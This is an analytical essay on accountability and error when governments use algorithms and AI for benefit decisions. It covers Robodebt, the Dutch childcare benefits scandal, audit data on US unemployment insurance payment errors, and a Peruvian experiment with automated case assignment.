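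Both an algorithm and human decisions contributed to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority used a self-learning model to select applications for checking, and nationality was one of its inputs. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that officials who reviewed the selected files were not told why the model had rated them risky. Officials also read the law so strictly that parents could lose a whole year's allowance over a small mistake.

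### Who can explain, correct and refuse

Young's joint work suggests that somebody can answer for an agency's decisions only if the agency can explain them. Young, Himmelreich and colleagues note that as AI analyses more dimensions of a problem, people find its decisions harder to understand. An agency that chooses a more powerful model may therefore be accepting that its staff will give claimants worse explanations.

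Staff also have to find and correct mistakes of every kind, and the same article argues for looking beyond the ones that attract political attention. Robodebt searched for overpayments, so it did not help people the government had underpaid.

Correcting individual cases is not enough if the rule stays in place. Carney, who had also sat on the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in 2017 that the department could not establish a debt by averaging alone. The department kept using the method and did not appeal the ruling. An appeal would have tested the method more publicly. Claimants who challenged their debts could win, but hundreds of thousands of others paid.

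Young, Bullock and Lecy recommended in 2019 that people keep the final decision on less structured tasks. The 2021 article's question of whether to permit AI at all comes earlier, before anyone has bought a system. *New development* (2026) describes how control can weaken later through "delegation drift", as information gaps widen and goals diverge between those who delegate work and the AI that does it. On this view, an agency that decides who is responsible when it installs the software will have to revisit that decision later.

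In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which people wrongly treat something as a moral agent, which hides the fact that nobody is answering for a decision. Saying "the computer decided" is a simple example. They argue that AI does not inevitably make responsibility disappear, because ethics sinks result from choices about technology and institutions, and officials can choose differently.

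Their argument starts from what accountability requires. Suppose an official gains *g* by breaking a rule, a supervisor catches her with probability *p*, and the penalty is a loss of *L*. She has a selfish reason to follow the rules if *pL* is greater than *g*. Schmitz and Bryson point out that people have lasting aversions to losing their status, liberty or income, so *L* matters to them. A developer can make software respond to a penalty, but can just as easily remove the response or delete the software's memory of the penalty. Switching off a faulty program therefore doesn't hold anyone accountable, though it may be a sensible thing to do.

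They conclude that humans must bear all the responsibility, and set three conditions for using AI in a bureaucracy:

- There must be clear and just lines of accountability to humans.
- The people who use a system must be able to verify that it works correctly.
- The system must not weaken the agency's ability to carry out the law faithfully or to provide long-term stability.

The word "just" matters in the first condition because, without it, an agency could comply by naming a junior official as responsible for software she can't change. Schmitz and Bryson use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, who absorbs the blame as a car's bodywork absorbs the force of a crash. They insist that a responsible official needs real discretion as well as something to lose.

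For the second condition, they distinguish understanding how a model works internally from checking what it does. If AI highlights where two documents disagree, an official can read both and see whether it is right. They think such checks are always possible in a bureaucracy as long as humans can still read its laws and decisions.

That seems too optimistic for predictions. If a model estimates a 70% chance that a child will come to harm and the child stays safe, the estimate may still have been right. An agency can test such estimates over thousands of cases, but a social worker dealing with one family can't. Schmitz and Bryson do allow for verification within a specified range of certainty, which is more useful to the agency than to the social worker.

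Robodebt supports their view that design matters more than opacity. Lawyers understood the method and a claimant with payslips could prove it wrong, yet the scheme continued for years. It also shows that being able to check a decision does little good if those in charge ignore the results. The cost of the failure fell largely on the public. The 2021 settlement included A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

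Their third condition draws on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who values the variety of moral outlooks among officials because it leads some of them to question instructions or blow the whistle. Colleen Taylor is one such official. An agency that replaces most of its caseworkers with software will have fewer people like her, even if it clearly assigns responsibility to those who remain. Schmitz and Bryson cite the 2021 article when they warn that misused AI could weaken an organisation's ability to improve itself, which may contribute to administrative evil.

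Anastasopoulos would keep more decisions in human hands, defending discretion in which an official gives reasons and answers for them. The proposal is a selective "centaur" model, in which AI supports officials but doesn't displace them. People would keep control of decisions that affect fairness, equity or rights, and citizens would still get explanations and be able to appeal. Schmitz and Bryson could accept most of this, since they also want humans to answer for everything. But nearly every decision to refuse or reclaim a benefit could affect fairness, equity or rights, so an agency that applied this test strictly would have little left to automate.

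### Do human reviewers catch mistakes?

Both proposals depend on officials noticing when software is wrong. Schmitz and Bryson warn of automation bias, but one of the studies they cite found that people did not follow advice from an algorithm more readily than the same advice from a human expert. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the first two with 605 and 904 participants and the third with 1,345 civil servants. In the second experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a group stereotype, whichever source it came from. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because the childcare benefits scandal had recently made them alert to discrimination.

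These results ease the concern that reviewers defer more to algorithms than to human experts, but a reviewer who defers equally to both may still miss the mistakes of both.

Evidence from real decisions is mixed. Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues tested their experimental method on an American trial in which a judge saw an algorithm's risk assessment in a random selection of bail cases. Seeing the assessment did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. The algorithm alone generally made worse decisions than the judge, whether or not the judge saw the assessment. By contrast, the committee for PMRA's Beryl Radin Award recognised an article on how AI and public managers' judgment together produce better decisions than either alone.

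The difference may depend on what the reviewer knows. A judge can hear a defendant's explanation, which gives her grounds to disagree with a score. An official who sees only the data the software used can find a mistake only by repeating the software's work. If the software is right 95 times in 100, she will spend most of her day confirming good decisions. A quota then gives her an incentive to stop looking closely.

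An agency can check whether this has happened by putting files with known mistakes into the reviewers' ordinary workload and counting how many mistakes they catch at their normal speed. If the reviewers miss most of the mistakes, the agency needs to give them more time, better information or fewer files before it can call them a safeguard.

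## What unemployment insurance data show about automation and errors

Unemployment insurance in the United States is one of the few complex benefit programmes with detailed, long-running records of official mistakes. Young has used these records with several groups of co-authors to test whether AI can spot mistakes and whether automation prevents them. The programme pays people part of their old wages while they look for work. Each state runs its own version, funded mostly by taxes on employers, and the federal government sets general guidelines and supervises.

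### Auditing a random sample of claims

In 1979 and 1980 a national commission investigated a small sample of benefit payments in six metropolitan areas. It found errors at much higher rates than earlier reports had shown, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *ET Handbook No. 395, 5th Edition*. The department started random audits in five states in 1981. Since 1987 it has required every state to run an audit programme, Benefit Accuracy Measurement, and in 2001 it expanded the programme to cover denied claims.

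According to U.S. Department of Labor guidelines, states draw random samples of paid and denied claims every week, and independent state investigators check whether each decision was right. For a paid claim, they verify the claimant's work history and eligibility and record who was responsible for any error.

Investigators check denied claims more narrowly, examining only the reason for the denial, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *UI Benefit Accuracy Measurement Fact Sheet*. If a state denied a woman benefits because she had quit her job, they check whether that decision was correct but not whether she had earned enough to qualify. The audits also cannot find eligible people who never applied.

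Federal policy has focused on overpayments. In 2022 Young and colleagues, including Himmelreich and the computer scientists Danylo Honcharov and Sucheta Soundarajan, traced this emphasis to a "war on fraud and error" in the 1970s. Congress has since passed several laws that require states to show they are looking for and correcting overpayments, but no equivalent law for underpayments.

The official figures seem to justify this. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Payment Integrity* puts overpayments at $4.55 billion in the 2025 reporting year, or 12.65% of spending, and underpayments at only $179 million. But these figures leave out claims that a state wrongly refuses outright, because the legal definition of an improper payment, quoted in the department's *UI Payment Integrity*, covers payments that a state made.

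The gap between overpayments and underpayments is much smaller in the data that Young and colleagues used, which include denied claims. Auditors found overpayments in 9.6% of all claims in those data and underpayments in 7.6%. These shares depend partly on how many denied claims the states sample, but they suggest that mistakes at the claimant's expense are far more common than the dollar figures imply. The National Employment Law Project's *Workers Denied* (2025) uses the audits of denied claims to argue for changes that would reduce wrongful denials.

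### Four values and one threshold

Young and colleagues judge unemployment insurance by four public values. Efficacy means eligible people get their money promptly and without undue trouble. Efficiency means avoiding needless cost, including overpayments. Integrity covers consistent policy, sound and secure data, decisions the agency can explain, and control over how its models work. Equity means the system does not disadvantage protected groups. Young and colleagues offer two tests of equity, though in practice a system can rarely pass both: whether the rate of underpayment is the same for every group, and whether a refusal is equally likely to be correct for every group.

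Efficacy and efficiency conflict whenever an agency is unsure who is eligible. Suppose an agency receives 100 claims, 70 of them from eligible people, and scores each claim from 0 to 100 by how likely the claimant is to qualify. Some eligible people get low scores and some ineligible people get high ones. The agency must then choose a minimum score for payment.

| Lowest score the agency pays | Ineligible people it pays | Eligible people it refuses |
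|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 | 2 |
| 60 | 7 | 7 |
| 80 | 2 | 22 |

Raising the threshold from 40 to 60 prevents eight improper payments but denies benefits to five more eligible people. Total mistakes fall from 17 to 14, so an agency that counted all mistakes equally would choose 60. If it considered a wrongful denial twice as bad as an improper payment, it would choose 40, where the weighted total is 19, compared with 21 at 60. Young and colleagues think a missed underpayment is usually worse for the claimant than a missed overpayment, since going without benefits can have severe consequences.

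The agency can reduce both kinds of mistake only if its scores become more accurate. Young and colleagues argue that AI could help with this if it looks for underpayments as well as overpayments.

### Training software to find mistakes

They tested the idea on 785,159 audited claims from 2002 to 2018, though their table of audit outcomes adds up to 779,598. Each claim had 228 features, such as the claimant's wages, occupation and age. They trained seven models on 80% of the claims and tested them on the other 20%. The models sorted claims into four groups: correct, overpaid, underpaid, and "wrong issue", meaning an error unrelated to payment.

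Auditors had found no error in 81% of the claims, so a program that always answered "no error" would be right 81% of the time without finding a single error. Young and colleagues therefore relied on precision and recall instead of accuracy. If a model flags 20 claims as underpaid and 15 of them are, its precision is 75%. If the full set contains 60 underpaid claims, the model has found 15 of them, and its recall is 25%.

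CatBoost was the best model overall. It builds a series of decision trees, which are flowcharts of questions about a claim, such as whether the person's wages exceeded a certain amount. Each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones, and the model combines their answers. CatBoost found 49% of the overpayments and 17% of the underpayments. None of the four deep learning models, which use neural networks with many layers, found more than 4% of the underpayments.

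This result is not very surprising, because deep learning tends to beat boosted trees on tables only when the dataset is big and most of the columns are continuous numbers. The audit data have many categorical columns, such as the state or the reason for a denial. CatBoost can use these directly. For the other models, the researchers had to turn each one into a set of yes-or-no columns, and they dropped some of those to keep the data manageable. They also suspected that the limited detail in the public data had hurt the neural networks' performance. The ranking dates from 2022 and none of the seven models was a language model, so it is a poor guide to how current systems would perform.

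Young and colleagues found underpaid claims very hard to tell apart from correct ones. Even CatBoost missed five out of six underpayments. Some of these errors may be random. The audit rules may also be better at finding overpayments, in which case a model trained on the audits would tend to miss underpayments too.

They tried to improve recall by penalizing mistakes on rare outcomes more heavily during training. The weight for an outcome was *N*/(*kn*), where *N* is the number of claims, *k* the number of possible outcomes and *n* the number of claims with that outcome. This formula gives a correct claim a weight of about 0.3 and an underpaid one about 3.3, so misclassifying an underpaid claim is penalized more than ten times as heavily as misclassifying a correct one. They also tried adding synthetic claims, which an algorithm blended from similar real ones.

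| CatBoost version | Overpayment precision | Overpayment recall | Underpayment precision | Underpayment recall | Correct claims recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74% | 49% | 69% | 17% | 98% |
| Reweighted | 34% | 82% | 24% | 50% | 53% |
| With synthetic claims | 68% | 45% | 55% | 18% | 97% |

Synthetic claims helped little. Reweighting nearly tripled the share of underpayments the model found, but it also produced many more false flags. Of 1,000 typical audited claims, about 76 are underpaid. The standard model would flag about 19 claims as underpaid, about 13 of them correctly, while the reweighted model would flag about 162, about 38 of them correctly. The reweighted model would also wrongly flag nearly half of correct claims as having some kind of error.

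Whether that is acceptable depends on what the agency does with flagged claims. An auditor who picked 162 claims at random would find about 12 underpayments, so even the reweighted model would make her roughly three times as productive. If the agency stopped people's benefits whenever the model flagged them, it would do great damage. Young and colleagues recommend the model only as support for human auditors. An agency that followed this advice would still need some random audits, because it could not learn from model-selected claims alone how common errors are overall or which kinds the model misses.

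The scores in the table are probably somewhat inflated, because the random split let the model learn from claims made in the same year as the ones it had to classify, which a working agency could not do. Young and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, training the model only on earlier years, and CatBoost again did best. They discuss equity but do not test it, since they did not compare results across racial groups or between men and women. CatBoost has an advantage on integrity because it ranks the features it relies on most, including past wages. That ranking is useful to a manager, but a particular claimant could not learn from it why the software had flagged her file.

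### Electronic filing and complicated rules

Agencies often use automation to try to prevent errors rather than find them afterwards. In *Complexity, errors, and administrative burdens*, Young, Compton and colleagues (2023) used 17 years of the audits from all 50 states (850 state-years) to examine how errors varied with automation and with the complexity of state rules. They counted only payment errors for which the state agency was at least partly responsible, and found them in 7.34% of audited claims.

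They measured complexity by counting how many of five rules a state had, such as extra money for claimants with dependants or a waiting period before the first payment. They measured automation by the number of audited claims that people had filed electronically. Electronic filing is not AI, and this measure would include claims filed through a web form even if a caseworker then handled every one.

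They used a Poisson regression, a standard method for analysing counts. In simplified form, their main model is:

log(expected errors) = log(audited claims) + 0.052 × complex rules + 0.028 × hundreds of electronic filings + other terms

Each additional rule raises the expected number of errors by about 5% (a factor of *e*^0.052), and each additional hundred electronic filings raises it by about 3%. The article's text gives these effects as 0.05% and 0.03%, a hundred times too small. The text also gives 4.5 more errors for every 100 more electronic filings, but the figure in the results table is 1.9. The 4.5 matches the table's figure for 100 more claimants who want to change occupation. For comparison, the average state audited 874 claims a year and found 64 agency errors.

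The finding about rules agrees with the U.S. Department of Labor's *Improper Payments Historical Information*, which reports that states with stringent or complex provisions tend to have higher improper payment rates. One of the five rules lets people count more recent wages if they would not otherwise qualify, and the number of states with this rule rose from 14 in 2002 to 37 in 2018. Repealing it might reduce errors, but some people would lose their benefits.

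The combination of complex rules and electronic filing also appeared to increase errors. In states with complex rules, the error rate was about 2.5 times higher where electronic filing was common than where it was not. Electronic filing made no detectable difference in states with simple rules, although Young and colleagues had expected automation to improve accuracy in simple programmes.

They suggest that the software may apply complicated law incorrectly. They also suggest that states may have cut experienced staff when they bought computers, or failed to supervise the new systems as rules changed. Court records lend some support to the first explanation. Esra Gules-Guctas studied 71 court dockets in which people contested algorithmic decisions on disability, unemployment and food benefits. Errors arose when flawed data, poor design or the limits of the system distorted the translation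 of statutes into code.

The regression cannot show which of these explanations is right, because states were not randomly assigned to electronic filing. The model accounts for nationwide changes from year to year, and Young and colleagues got similar results when they also accounted for fixed differences between states. But if a state cut its staff and moved claims online in the same year, the estimated effect of electronic filing could include errors caused by the staff cuts.

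It is also unclear whether the filing variable includes telephone claims as well as online ones. According to the text, people filed 46.6% of audited claims electronically between 2006 and 2018, but the summary table gives an average of 85% for the whole period. Telephone claims made up another 38%, which would bring the total to 84.6%. If the variable includes them, the study is about a broad move away from paper and face-to-face contact, and it provides less evidence about the internet.

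### Fewer errors, but not equal ones

*Administrative Errors and Race* (Compton, Young and colleagues, 2023), another article by the same four researchers, is more favourable to automation. They analysed individual claims from 53 unemployment insurance programmes between 2002 and 2018. Non-white claimants were more likely than white claimants to be underpaid because of agency errors. Automated contact with the agency was associated with fewer errors than face-to-face contact for every group, including Black and Hispanic claimants, but some racial disparities persisted.

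This seems to contradict the finding that errors were more common where more claims were filed electronically, but Compton and colleagues compared individual claims, while the other article compared whole states and years. If people with straightforward claims tend to file online and people with difficult ones go to an office, online claims will contain fewer errors even in a state whose computer system has increased errors overall. In-person filing also accounted for only about 11% of audited claims from 2006 to 2018, so it is a narrow benchmark for judging automation.

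Even if states made no errors, Black and white claimants would not receive equal benefits. In *Racial Inequality in the U.S. Unemployment Insurance System*, Skandalis, Marinescu and Massenkoff found an 18.3% gap between the two groups' entitlements. After accounting for claimants' work histories, they found that differences between state rules alone produced an 8.4% gap. An audit would not count any of that gap as an error if each state had applied its own rules correctly.

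### An experiment with automatic assignment

*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a field experiment in Peru that avoids the main weakness of the American data, because the researchers assigned the automation at random. They worked with the national environmental enforcement agency, whose legal analysts handle cases against firms accused of violations. Managers chose the cases for 39 analysts, and an algorithm chose them for another 56. The experiment covered 1,405 cases in the second half of 2023.

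The algorithm was an optimisation rule designed to get as many cases finished as possible, given how long each should take and how much time each analyst had. It did not learn from data. It also spread the work more evenly than managers did.

About 40% of all cases were completed by the end of the year. Algorithmic assignment lowered the completion rate by about five percentage points compared with assignment by managers, but this estimate is only suggestive because it is statistically significant only at the 10% level. Ferreira and Cermeño León found no detectable change in fines or appeals.

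The likely reason is that managers knew their staff and tended to give complex cases to experienced analysts, which the algorithm largely did not do. Nearly all of the estimated loss was in complex cases. For simple ones, the difference between manager and algorithm was less than one percentage point. Similarly, in the American data, automation was associated with more errors only where the rules were complicated, although the Peruvian study measured delay, not accuracy.

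The comparison between the algorithm and the managers was not quite even, however. The agency ran the algorithm in June, before it had hired 34 of the analysts, so the software prepared lists for people whose identities were not yet known. Managers also had fewer analysts to consider than usual, which may have helped them choose well. A system that used data on each analyst's experience, or that let managers change its lists, might have done better.

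The agency also tried a milder form of automation, showing analysts a suggested completion date for some of their cases. This raised timely completion by about four points, mostly among cases that managers had assigned, though the statistical significance was again weak.

People's willingness to use such tools may depend on their position. In a 2022 study by Huang, Kim and colleagues, including Young, 600 Taiwanese public employees completed a 12-round simulation, some of them with an AI tool to support their decisions. Managers supported the tool more than staff did before the simulation, and their support also grew more. Another experiment, *AI adoption in public administration*, found that managers and other employees were mostly sceptical of AI and preferred it in a supporting role. The tool in Taiwan only gave advice, so managers might be less enthusiastic about an algorithm like the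 Peruvian one, which took over part of their job.
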